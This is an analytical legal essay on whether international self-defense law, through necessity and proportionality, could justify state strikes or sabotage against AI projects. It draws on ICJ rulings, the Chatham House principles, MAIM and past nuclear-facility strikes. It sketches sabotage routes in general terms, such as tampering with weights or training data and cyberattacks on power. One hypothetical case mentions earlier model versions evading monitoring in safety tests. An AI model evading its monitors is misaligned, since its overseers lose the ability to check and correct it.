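# Necessity and proportionality limits on self-defense strikes against AI projects

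## Self-defense in international law and the proposals to strike AI projects

Necessity and proportionality are the two limits that international law places on a state fighting in self-defense. Necessity means the state may use force only if no practical alternative is likely to end or avert the attack. Proportionality means its defensive force, taken as a whole, must not be excessive. Lawyers developed these limits for armies, warships and armed bands, but since 2023 several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed or predicted attacks by states on data centers where a rival is building an AI system that the attacking state considers too dangerous to exist. A strike here means any operation against an AI project that amounts to a use of force, whether by bombs or by a cyber operation with comparable effects.

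These writers usually have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. They fear that its developers will lose control of it, with human extinction as the worst outcome, or will keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. A state that bombs a data center to prevent either outcome does certain harm now to avoid a harm that may never come, a choice the law of self-defense has rarely had to address.

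### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty to which nearly every state belongs, forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. Bombing a data center without the consent of the host state (the state where the project is located) is a use of force against that state, whether or not its government runs the project. The ban on threats is relevant to any attempt to deter an AI project by threatening to destroy it. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice took the view that a state may not threaten force that it could not lawfully use.

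The UN Security Council can authorize force if it finds a threat to the peace and considers that sanctions and other peaceful measures would be inadequate or have already proved so. It can do this before any attack has occurred, so in principle it could approve a strike on an AI facility at a very early stage. But nine of the fifteen members must agree, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto, so the Council is very unlikely to authorize an attack on American or Chinese data centers.

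Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the inherent right of a state to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". The state needs no prior permission from the Security Council, but it must immediately report what it has done, and its right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. A government planning a strike on its own authority would almost certainly appeal to this article.

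The rules on how much force a defender may use, and on what it must try first, come from customary international law rather than Article 51. Customary law is unwritten and grows out of what states do in the belief that the law obliges them to do it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, confirmed these rules in 1986 in Nicaragua's case against the United States. But the Court can hear disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and most uses of force never reach it, so lawyers rely on state practice and scholarly restatements. *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005) is an influential restatement that grew out of a questionnaire and a meeting of British academics and practitioners at Chatham House, a London research institute. These Chatham House principles have no official standing, and not every participant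 agreed with all of them.

### Armed attack and imminence

Article 51 requires an armed attack before a state may use force in self-defense. Wilmshurst defines this as an intentional intervention in or against another state, without that state's consent or legal justification, that involves armed force. She excludes even ruinous economic damage, and her examples include a computer virus that paralyzes a stock exchange or disables the controls of a water supply. Many governments have since accepted that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its effects resemble those of bombing, so an attack on a water supply's controls might now qualify. Lawyers also disagree about scale. The Court has suggested that minor uses of force fall short of an armed attack, while the Chatham House principles contain no such threshold. One participant, Christopher Greenwood, who later became a judge of the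 Court, complained that the threshold had never made sense but that the world appeared to be stuck with it. An AI catastrophe would almost certainly be large enough, but it might not be intentional, and Wilmshurst's definition requires intent.

Some lawyers read "occurs" in Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and allow no force until an attack has started. The more common view permits anticipatory self-defense against an imminent attack, meaning that the attack is about to happen or the last chance to stop it is passing. Supporters of this view trace it to the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces crossed into the United States to destroy a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The International Court of Justice left the question open in the Nicaragua case, and in 2005 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, endorsed the wider view. Wilmshurst notes that the two camps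 differ less than they appear to, because many of the literalists count an attack as begun once preparations are well advanced and the attacker has both the intent and the capability. How close the attack must be is harder to settle. Wilmshurst puts less weight on timing than on whether a state still has a chance to defend itself. On her account, it may act when any further delay would leave it unable to do so effectively, and the gravity of the threat bears on that judgment. She writes that force against threats that have not yet taken shape, which lawyers often call preventive self-defense, has "no basis in international law". One reason is that nobody can establish afterwards whether the danger would have materialized.

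Necessity and proportionality matter only once a state has a right of self-defense, and it has no such right without an armed attack to repel. We therefore assume, for the sake of argument, that the threat from an AI project could count as an imminent armed attack.

It is a large assumption. A company that trains a superintelligence to cure diseases or make money does not intend to attack anybody. If it loses control of the system and people die in other countries, that would ordinarily be called an accident. Even a government that wants superintelligence for military advantage may have no plan to use it against anyone in particular. Wilmshurst requires an actual threat against the defending state from an attacker with both the intention and the capability to attack. She denies that possession of weapons of mass destruction creates a right of self-defense without hostile intent, and a partly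 trained AI model is a weaker basis for that right than such weapons are.

The Chatham House principles give defenders of strikes some support. They allow a state to consider how hard it is to determine intent and how catastrophic a mistake would be, and they treat an indiscriminate attack as an attack on each state it threatens. These points help justify a strike when a government cannot tell whether its rival means harm, but they do little to justify one against a developer who plainly means none. Arguing that the AI itself is the attacker would be novel, and awkward when the system does not exist yet.

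The law discussed so far is jus ad bellum, which governs when a state may resort to force. International humanitarian law governs how fighting is conducted. Its rules apply to each attack separately, regardless of who started the war. A state acting in lawful self-defense could therefore still commit a war crime by flattening a neighborhood around a data center. A strike that destroys only computer chips and kills nobody can still violate Article 2(4) if the state had no right to use force. Lawyers use the term "proportionality" in both areas, but with different meanings. In humanitarian law, they compare the civilian harm expected from a particular attack with its military advantage, whereas in the law of self-defense they assess the operation as a whole.

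"Necessity" also has a second meaning in international law. The state of necessity is a separate excuse in the law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission restated in 2001. It can excuse a state that breaks an obligation if that is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The peril need not come from an attacker, so the excuse seems to fit AI accidents. A government that bombed a foreign data center would still have a weak case for it, because the Commission ruled it out for breaches of peremptory norms, the small set of rules from which no state may depart, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them.

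### Who has proposed or predicted strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, made the idea of striking AI projects famous. In March 2023, two weeks after the release of GPT-4, he published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in TIME magazine. He called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs under a multinational agreement, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. Yudkowsky was making a policy argument and did not try to justify the airstrike under the UN Charter. It would be hard to justify as self-defense,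 since a state that has not signed an agreement does not commit an armed attack by ignoring it.

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recast the idea of striking AI projects in terms of nuclear strategy. It introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. If one great power races toward superintelligence, its rivals' survival is in danger, either from a system that nobody controls or from the power that controls it. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it is finished. Each power can foresee this, so, according to the thesis, none dares to race.

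The argument depends on sabotage being fairly easy. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. They think a state would find it very hard to protect a project by building underground, because an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in. They call physical attacks "likely unnecessary" because cheaper methods should be enough.

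The paper seems to offer MAIM as both a forecast and a recommendation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mostly present it as the situation the great powers are already in. But they also suggest that states improve their ability to cripple AI projects by cyberattack, partly to avoid resorting to missiles, and that they agree on the steps of the escalation ladder, place data centers far from cities and open them to inspection. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also finds both a descriptive and a normative thesis in the paper. He breaks the descriptive one into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. First, China must expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence (he gives this about 70 percent). Second, China must carry out attacks that delay the American project by at least six months (about 60 percent,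 given the first premise). Third, the United States must back down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent). Multiplied together, these give roughly a one-in-four chance that the dynamic takes hold. The numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they show that the forecast depends on several uncertain premises, even before considering the objection that MAIM would end in escalation.

MAIM is a theory about what frightened states will do, and it gives them no legal justification. Its milder measures may not need to be justified as self-defense. Espionage is not a use of force, and quietly spoiling a training run probably is not either, though it may break other rules. A missile strike is a use of force, and a cyberattack that wrecks a power plant very likely is too. The term "preventive sabotage" in *Superintelligence Strategy* is unfortunate for these attacks, because Wilmshurst excludes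 prevention from self-defense. To bring a MAIM strike within Article 51, a government would have to show that the danger was no longer just an emerging shift in the balance of power but an attack it was about to lose the chance to stop.

MIRI staff have tried to supply the missing legal framework with a complete draft treaty, published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.). A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit the largest training runs, track AI chips and inspect suspected sites. If a state or anyone else set out to build superintelligence anyway, parties could take Protective Action, the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or military action against a dangerous AI project. Unlike Yudkowsky in 2023, Scher and colleagues appeal directly to Article 51. They argue that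 superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and that the speed of the threat may require states to act in self-defense pre-emptively. On this reasoning, building the system triggers the right to self-defense, whatever the builder intends. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

An analyst at a Washington think tank has also raised the idea. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported in September that Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security wants the United States to prepare for extreme measures, including military strikes, to stop China from reaching human-level AI. That preparation would include working out what intelligence could justify such a step. Stokes does not speak for the government.

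No government appears to have claimed a right to strike an AI project because of what the AI might do. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that Iran could attack US-linked AI data centers in the Middle East if the United States bombed it again. But he was talking about the American stock market and did not suggest that the AI was dangerous. The threat is somewhat credible because Iran has attacked data centers before. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the region on March 1, and Iranian state media justified one of the attacks by citing the site's support for American military and intelligence operations. Those were not AI data centers, according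 to *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026).

### Three cases

There is no real strike of this kind to examine, so the following cases are hypothetical. In each, a foreign government (the threatened state) believes that an AI project will soon produce a superintelligence and is considering a strike on it.

Case A is a secret training site in a small state without nuclear weapons. The host state's defense ministry runs it in a converted factory 15 kilometers from a town of 40,000 people. The building holds about 50,000 smuggled AI chips and some 200 staff, most of them civilians. A gas-fired power station supplies electricity to the site, the town and the town's hospital. The threatened state's analysts think the training run will finish in six weeks. Their evidence consists of shipping records, satellite images of waste heat, the testimony of one engineer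 who defected, and intercepted messages in which officials discuss using the system to shut down the threatened state's air defenses and power grid. No outsider has entered the site. The host government denies that it exists and has refused inspection for two months.

Case B is the open national project of a nuclear-armed great power with a permanent seat on the Security Council. The government runs it across fourteen large data centers, five of them on the edges of major cities. Three do most of the training, but all fourteen hold recent copies of the model, and the same buildings handle bank payments, hospital records and military logistics. Most estimates put superintelligence twelve to eighteen months away, though some respected researchers think the project will not get there at all. The government publishes the project's budget and boasts about its progress, but the danger it poses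 is uncertain. Officials talk about prosperity and national security and have announced no plan to attack anyone. They say they would discuss a mutual halt, but they refuse inspections unless their rivals accept the same. They have also begun work on an underground site, which will not be ready for four years.

Case C is a private company's project in a state willing to talk. The company trains its model on one campus outside a mid-sized city, where 3,000 people work, and rents additional computing power in two other countries. It plans to start its final training run in four months and expects the run to take two months. The evidence is unusually good and mostly public. It consists of the company's own safety tests, in which earlier versions of the model evaded monitoring, and statements by two engineers who resigned. The company accepts the test results but disputes what they imply. It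 wants to sell software and intends no harm, so the fear is purely of an accident. The host government can legally suspend the project but has not done so. It has offered to let foreign experts inspect the campus within three weeks.

The threatened state would face a further obstacle in Case C because the developer is not a state. In a 2004 advisory opinion, the Court described Article 51 as concerning an armed attack by one state against another. Wilmshurst rejects the inference that private groups can never trigger the right of self-defense, but she would allow force on another state's territory only if the attack is large-scale and that state is evidently unable or unwilling to deal with the group itself.

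## What the Court and the Chatham House principles require

Even if a threatened state shows that an AI project amounts to an imminent armed attack, it may not use force if something milder would work, or more force than the danger calls for. Both limits appear in the letters that settled the *Caroline* affair. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, told Britain that it had to show a necessity of self-defense "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that even then, British forces could do nothing unreasonable or excessive, since an act that necessity justifies must be "limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it". Wilmshurst still uses this wording as a starting point for both limits.

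Governments that use force today nearly always call it necessary and proportionate. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, calls the phrase a "ritual incantation". It does little to explain what the limits require, so lawyers rely heavily on four decisions of the International Court of Justice. These provide limited guidance. In three, the Court had already rejected the claim that an armed attack had given rise to a right of self-defense, so its remarks on necessity and proportionality only reinforced that result. The fourth is an advisory opinion, which is not binding. None dealt with a state that had struck first to avert an attack.

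### The Court's four decisions

The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States confined self-defense to measures "proportional to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it" (paragraph 176).

The United States had supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations. It said it was defending El Salvador, whose own rebels were receiving weapons through Nicaragua. The Court found no armed attack by Nicaragua, which was enough to defeat the claim, but in paragraph 237 it also tested the American measures for necessity and proportionality. El Salvador's government had completely repulsed the rebels' major offensive in January 1981, and the American measures began that December, or in March at the earliest. They were not necessary, because the main danger to El Salvador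 had already passed without them. The Court also held that the mining and the attacks on ports and oil installations could not have been proportionate to the aid the Salvadoran rebels had received, whatever its exact scale. It left open whether support for the contras was proportionate, and it criticized the United States for continuing long after any armed attack could have been under way.

That ruling concerned a defender who acted too late, whereas a state that bombs an AI project is more likely to act too early. In both situations, the same reasoning allows a state to use force only while the danger exists. If the government in Case B suspended training in the eleventh month, its rivals could not justify a strike in the twelfth month with an argument for war they had prepared in the tenth.

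The International Court of Justice (2003) examined the choice of targets more closely in *Oil Platforms*, which Iran brought against the United States over two American attacks during the Iran-Iraq war. On October 16, 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged Kuwaiti tanker, and injured six of its crew. Three days later American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Reshadat complex, where Iraqi attacks had already stopped production, according to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003). The following April the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, which injured ten sailors. Four days later American forces attacked two more complexes, Salman and Nasr, and by Iran's account put both out of normal operation for about four years. The United States argued that the platforms gathered intelligence on passing ships, relayed military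 communications and served as bases for helicopter and small-boat attacks.

The Court was not convinced that the platforms had this military role. It accepted the claim for the sake of argument and still found neither attack necessary (paragraph 76), under a requirement it called "strict and objective" (paragraph 73). The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines and attacks on neutral ships, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms, which did not suggest that it saw destroying them as necessary. In the first operation, American forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity", without having identified it beforehand as a military target.

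The Court treated the missing complaint as evidence of what the United States had believed at the time. It did not make complaining a formal requirement for every defender. Still, a government that had protested for a year about a rival's race to superintelligence could have difficulty justifying a strike on particular buildings it had never mentioned. The threatened state in Case A is better placed, because the host government has spent two months refusing inspection of the targeted site. In Case B, if the threatened state had planned to hit the three data centers that do most of the training, adding a fourth because aircraft happened to be nearby would look a lot like the attack on the extra platform.

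In paragraph 77, the Court treats the proportionality of the two attacks differently. The first might have been proportionate if it had been necessary. The second was part of Operation Praying Mantis, in which American forces also sank or destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft, and the Court refused to assess the attack on the platforms in isolation. The operation was a response to a single mine, laid by an unidentified party, that had severely damaged one warship without sinking it or killing anyone. The Court found that neither the operation as a whole nor even the part directed at the platforms was proportionate. A government therefore cannot justify a campaign by defending each strike separately. If the threatened state in Case B first had to destroy air defenses to reach three data centers, that destruction would also count in judging whether its response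 was proportionate.

In *Oil Platforms*, the Court rejected Iran's claim because the treaty Iran relied on protected only trade between Iran and the United States, which the attacks had not interrupted. Several judges objected that the Court had not needed to discuss self-defense, but that discussion remains its most detailed treatment of necessity and proportionality.

The Court returned to the scale of defensive operations in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Rebel groups based in eastern Congo had raided Uganda, and Uganda had sent its army deep into the country, where it took towns and airports, including the airport at Kisangani. The Court found that Uganda had no right of self-defense against Congo, since the evidence did not tie the Congolese government to the raids. It said it had no need to examine necessity or proportionality, but observed in paragraph 147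 that taking airports and towns many hundreds of kilometers from the border seemed neither proportionate to the raids nor necessary to stop them. The observation is a single sentence with little reasoning behind it. Uganda's difficulty was that its conquests had so little to do with the cross-border raids. Distance alone is unlikely to have been the objection, because the source of an attack may be far from any border, as a data center usually would be.

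In the next paragraph the Court added that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect perceived security interests more broadly. A worried state has other options, including going to the Security Council. This poses a problem for MAIM, the theory that great powers will sabotage one another's superintelligence projects, because much of the action it predicts is meant to protect a state's position in the balance of power.

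These three judgments concerned fairly small-scale violence. People who want to strike AI projects fear national subjugation or human extinction, so the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) would be more useful to them. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use such weapons. In paragraph 41 the Court confirmed that necessity and proportionality apply to all self-defense, whatever the weapon. Some states argued that a nuclear response could never be proportionate, because it would probably escalate into an exchange that devastated everyone. In paragraph 42 the Court declined to hold that proportionality alone excludes nuclear weapons in all circumstances, though any use would also have to satisfy humanitarian law. In paragraph 43 it declined to quantify the risk of escalation and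 told states to bear in mind the nature of the weapons and their profound risks. The danger of escalation is therefore relevant to proportionality, but the Court gave no method for weighing it, and the opinion offers no further guidance to a government planning to attack the nuclear-armed power in Case B.

Defenders of strikes are most likely to cite paragraph 97. In it, the judges could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defense, when its survival is at stake. They split seven to seven on this part of the answer, and the President's casting vote carried it. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) pointed out that if nuclear weapons are lawful at all, necessity and proportionality would seem to confine them to such extreme cases. On that view, the Court left open the only situation in which the question could arise.

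A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to wipe out or subjugate its people could argue that it faces such an extreme circumstance. But the Court said only that it could not tell whether a threat to a state's survival would make using nuclear weapons lawful. Paragraph 97 also does not suspend necessity and proportionality, so a state fighting for its existence must still try other means that might work and use no more force than it needs. At most, such a government can conclude that the Court would not rule out very destructive force in advance when the danger is great enough.

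### The Chatham House principles

The Court has said little about what counts as an alternative to force or how to measure excess. The Chatham House principles give more detail on both. Wilmshurst was a senior lawyer at the British Foreign Office until 2003, when she resigned because she considered the invasion of Iraq unlawful. Those who answered her questionnaire two years later included the Foreign Office's Legal Adviser, Michael Wood, his predecessor, Franklin Berman, and several barristers who argued cases before international courts.

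A court can use expert opinion such as the Chatham House principles as evidence of what the law is, although Wilmshurst presented them only as a basis for comment and further refinement. Twenty years later, O'Meara still cites them on when force counts as a last resort.

Under Principle 3, on necessity, a state may use force only to end an attack or avert an imminent one, and only if no practical alternative is likely to be effective. Because the alternative must be practical, a state need not try diplomacy that cannot succeed in time. "Likely" is harder to apply, because Wilmshurst uses two thresholds. The principle refers to alternatives that are likely to work, but in her commentary she also asks whether there is time to try measures with "a reasonable chance" of working. Suppose that in Case C the threatened state gives inspections a 40 percent chance of leading the host government to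 suspend the project. Inspections are then unlikely to succeed, but many people would call 40 percent a reasonable chance. When the alternative to trying them is to bomb a campus where 3,000 people work, the lower threshold seems the better reading.

Force must also have some prospect of working. Wilmshurst writes that before attacking a private group in a state that is not directly responsible for it, the defender must show that force will meet the danger and that nothing else will. The point comes from Colin Warbrick of Durham University, who wrote in his answer to the questionnaire that futility is the clearest sign that force is not necessary. He was drawing on European human rights law, which sets a stricter standard, but the same reasoning applies to self-defense. A strike that destroys a building full of chips may do nothing to avert the danger if copies of the model keep running elsewhere.

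In his questionnaire answers, Vaughan Lowe, then a professor at Oxford, added two points about necessity. He argued that a state must keep asking throughout an operation whether it needs more force, and may not launch a plan and simply let it run to the end. This would matter if rival powers agreed in advance on an escalation ladder, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, and one of them then climbed it automatically. Lowe also asked whether the threatened state itself needs to act, or whether another state is able and willing to do so. In Case C the obvious candidate is the host government. Wilmshurst would let a host state deal with a private group in its own way before foreign forces intervene, except in "the most compelling emergency".

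Principle 5 contains two tests of proportionality. Under the amount-of-force test, a state may use no more force, taken as a whole, than it needs to end or avert the attack. Under the balance-of-harm test, the physical and economic damage it does must not be excessive in relation to the harm expected from the attack. Lowe gave an example of force that fails each test. A state fails the first if it kills attackers it could have disarmed. It fails the second if it heavily bombs a naval base to stop one frigate and a dozen soldiers on their way to occupy an uninhabited island, even if bombing the base is the only way to stop them.

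In Case A, the amount-of-force and balance-of-harm tests can give different results. If the threatened state could stop the training run by cutting a single power line, flattening the converted factory would fail the amount-of-force test. If it could stop the run only by destroying the power station, which also supplies the town's hospital, the strike would pass that test because no lesser force would work. The strike could still fail the balance-of-harm test if the deaths and damage were too great to justify stopping the run.

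The amount-of-force test has more support than the balance-of-harm test. Wilmshurst calls the first another way of looking at necessity, and hardly anyone disputes it. She introduces the second more cautiously, as something that proportionality "has been said to mean in addition". As authority, she cites a 2004 statement to the House of Lords by the British Attorney General, who said that force must be proportionate to the threat and limited to what is necessary to deal with it. Her wording of the balance-of-harm test closely follows Lowe's answer to the questionnaire. The test is probably good law, and it matches the widespread conviction that some defensive wars do too much harm, but the Court has never set it out in these terms. This is a serious gap for strikes on AI projects, because the strongest argument for them is that the catastrophe would be much worse than the bombing.

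Even the phrase "harm expected from the attack" can be read in two ways. Lowe's version refers to the harm that a successful attack could reasonably be expected to cause, which suggests assuming the attack succeeds and then estimating the damage. One could also discount that damage by the chance that the attack would never happen or would fail. The two readings give very different answers when the danger is speculative.

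### What force must be proportionate to

Warbrick thought international law had not settled what defensive force should be proportionate to. He offered three candidates: the damage the attack has done and threatens to do if it continues, the force needed to end it, and the force needed to prevent another one if the attacker gives no satisfactory guarantees. He was wary of relying on damage already suffered, because that encourages governments to pass off punishment as self-defense. He also thought a state may use more force when an attack threatens its survival than when it threatens a lesser interest. That would help a state facing superintelligence if it could show that its survival was in danger.

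The other participants did not agree on an answer. Gerry Simpson, then at the London School of Economics, took proportionality to mean that attack and response should be similar in scale. Wood and Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, mentioned only the force needed for defense. Christopher Greenwood, like Lowe, wanted the result to justify the harm. Recapturing an uninhabited rock or rescuing a single hostage might require a high level of force and cause many casualties, he wrote, but one would have to question whether either was proportionate. He did not think the same reasoning required a small country to surrender to an invader it could not defeat.

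Simpson's measure has some support in the Court's judgments, which compared the mining of ports with the aid that rebels had received, and Operation Praying Mantis with the damage to one ship. But it cannot work unchanged for a first strike. If an AI project has not yet harmed anyone, there is no past attack to compare the response with, so any force would be excessive. Simpson recognized part of this problem, noting that ending a serious threat may take measures far out of proportion to the original attack. If lawyers compare the response with the threat instead, proportionality starts to merge with necessity. He found the law on anticipatory self-defense even less clear, since it is uncertain whether a state may counter only the attack it expects now or later ones as well.

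Daniel Bethlehem, who became the Foreign Office's Legal Adviser the following year, thought the Court was wrong to deny governments any latitude on necessity. He proposed that once an attack has begun, a state should consider its scale and the harm under way, while a state acting beforehand should consider the scale of the threatened attack and the force needed to deal with it effectively. Like Lowe's answer, which also concerns averting an imminent attack, the second test suits a strike on an AI project better than any comparison with past harm. It also depends almost entirely on the threatened state's forecast. Berman similarly thought that assessing the threat reasonably was a bigger problem than choosing reasonable means, and he denied that Iraq's supposed weapons could have justified invading and occupying the country in self-defense.

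Bethlehem acknowledged that practice was cruder than his proposal. In October 2003, an Islamic Jihad bombing killed 19 people. The next day Israel bombed Syria, which backed the group, but killed no one. The Security Council did not condemn Israel, and Bethlehem inferred that its members still roughly compared the response with the attack. If he was right, they would react unfavorably to a strike that killed hundreds of people to prevent a disaster nobody has seen, even if it satisfied a forward-looking test.

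An older source for the forward-looking approach is Roberto Ago's 1980 addendum to his eighth report on state responsibility for the International Law Commission. Ago treated necessity and proportionality in self-defense as two aspects of one idea. A state must have been unable to get the same result with less force or none. In his view, proportionality relates defensive action to its purpose, which is to halt and repel an attack, or to prevent one if the law allows preventive self-defense at all. The action need not resemble the attack, and it may have to be much larger. For example, a state that has suffered a series of small raids may respond with a single big operation to end them.

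Ago's approach removes Simpson's difficulty, but by itself it sets no upper limit on the damage. If only a huge bombardment could save an uninhabited rock, the bombardment would be proportionate. The balance-of-harm test is meant to prevent that result. Ago's approach also requires lawyers to agree on the purpose of defensive force, and the Israeli legal scholar David Kretzmer doubted that they did. In *The Inherent Right to Self-Defence and Proportionality in Jus Ad Bellum* (2013), he argued that many disputes about proportionality are really disputes about aims. Some lawyers think a state may only repel the present attack, while others think it may also prevent the next one or deter the attacker from trying again, so they disagree about how much force is too much. Once the aim is settled, Kretzmer would ask whether the means suit it and, in some cases, whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

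Georg Nolte, who later became a judge of the Court, replied the same year in *Multipurpose Self-Defence, Proportionality Disoriented*. He feared that proportionality would stop restraining states if they could choose among several aims, because a government that had used too much force for one aim could always justify it by naming a more ambitious one. He wanted to limit self-defense to halting and repelling attacks.

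Nolte's position is the safer one for strikes on AI projects, which can have many aims. A government might want to stop one training run, set a rival back by a year, discourage every other country from trying, or keep its own lead. The force needed rises sharply from the first aim to the last. Only stopping the run that constitutes the imminent attack fits comfortably within the traditional purpose of self-defense. Delay fits if it gives time for something else to remove the danger. Deterrence is the central idea of MAIM, but a strike meant mainly to deter other governments looks like punishment, which Wilmshurst excludes from self-defense.

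O'Meara separates two parts of necessity that others tend to run together. The first is whether a state needs force at all. Force must be a last resort, so a state that can block a cyberattack by repairing the weakness in its own network may not use force against the attacker. The second is where a state may direct its force. It may strike only military targets connected with the attack, and it must direct its force at whoever is responsible. A state that needs force could therefore still break the law by striking the wrong target. He finds support for this in *Oil Platforms*, where the Court treated the nature of the target as one aspect of necessity and proportionality.

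O'Meara judges the total amount of force under proportionality. He compares it mainly with the defensive purpose, as Ago did, but he also counts the overall harm to civilians and to the interests of other states. In Case C, those states would include the two where the company rents computing power. The means of defense need not match the means of attack, so a state may answer a cyberattack with bombs, or the reverse, if it does no more than the defense requires. But hacking a data center is not always easier to justify than bombing it. If malware could spread unpredictably, O'Meara thinks it may be impossible to use it proportionately.

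A government that wants to strike an AI project therefore has to answer these questions:

1. Could anything short of force, including action by the host state, avert the attack in time?
2. Does the danger still exist on the day of the strike, and is force likely to remove it?
3. Is every target a military one with a real connection to the threatened attack?
4. Does the operation as a whole use more force than it takes to avert that attack?
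5. Is the damage to the host state, its civilians and other countries excessive in relation to the harm expected from the attack?

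## How the limits were applied to strikes on nuclear facilities

Governments have already faced most of these questions over nuclear facilities. A reactor or uranium enrichment plant does no harm abroad while it runs normally. A state that bombs one is acting against a weapon its enemy might make there and later use, much as a state that bombed a data center would be acting against an AI system that does not exist yet. Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear facilities in Iran in June 2025, and again during a much larger campaign that began in February 2026. Most lawyers who judged these strikes first asked whether there was any armed attack to defend against, and many stopped once they decided there was not. They therefore often wrote little about necessity and proportionality, but these strikes are still the closest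 state practice to an attack on an AI project.

### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was finishing for Iraq outside Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defense, because Iraq intended to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. It said it had tried for years to persuade France and Italy to stop supplying the technology. It also said it could not wait until the reactor was running, because bombing it then might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

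Twelve days later, the UN Security Council strongly condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations". All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favor. The Council also considered Iraq entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

Much of the debate concerned whether Israel had run out of peaceful options. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's head said its inspectors had found no breach. Israel replied that Iraq could deceive the inspectors, or expel them once it had what it needed. Roger Richter, an inspector who resigned after the raid, told American senators much the same.

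The United States gave two reasons for condemning Israel's strike that are hard to reconcile. Jeane Kirkpatrick, its ambassador to the UN, told the Council that the American judgment rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. That objection concerns necessity, and it implies that Israel might have acted lawfully after another year of failed diplomacy. But Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), whose author once helped draft American letters to the Council on the use of force, quotes a broader American position. On that view, there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and the mere capacity to destroy another state "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis" for defensive force. If so, even exhausting diplomacy would not have made the strike lawful, because Israel did not yet have an attack to defend against.

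Proportionality played little part in the assessment of Israel's strike on Osirak. Israel hit one target in one raid and killed eleven people, which is about as restrained as an airstrike on a major facility can be. Osirak suggests that precision does not make up for failing the necessity test, so the threatened state in Case A may not win sympathy just because its attack on the converted factory is precise.

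It is also doubtful whether the raid removed the danger. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting toward a nuclear weapons option without a firm program, and that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to begin a much better-funded one, hidden from the inspectors who could have visited the reactor.

### The Syrian reactor

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The IAEA concluded four years later that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared. Israel made no legal claim, sent no report to the Security Council, and did not publicly admit the raid until 2018. Syria denied that there had been a reactor and cleared away the ruins.

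Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, attributes the muted reaction to secrecy on both sides. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), he warns that neither silence nor an expression of "understanding" is evidence that states accept a strike as lawful. A government that secretly sabotaged an AI project might likewise escape condemnation, but this would not establish a right to sabotage such projects.

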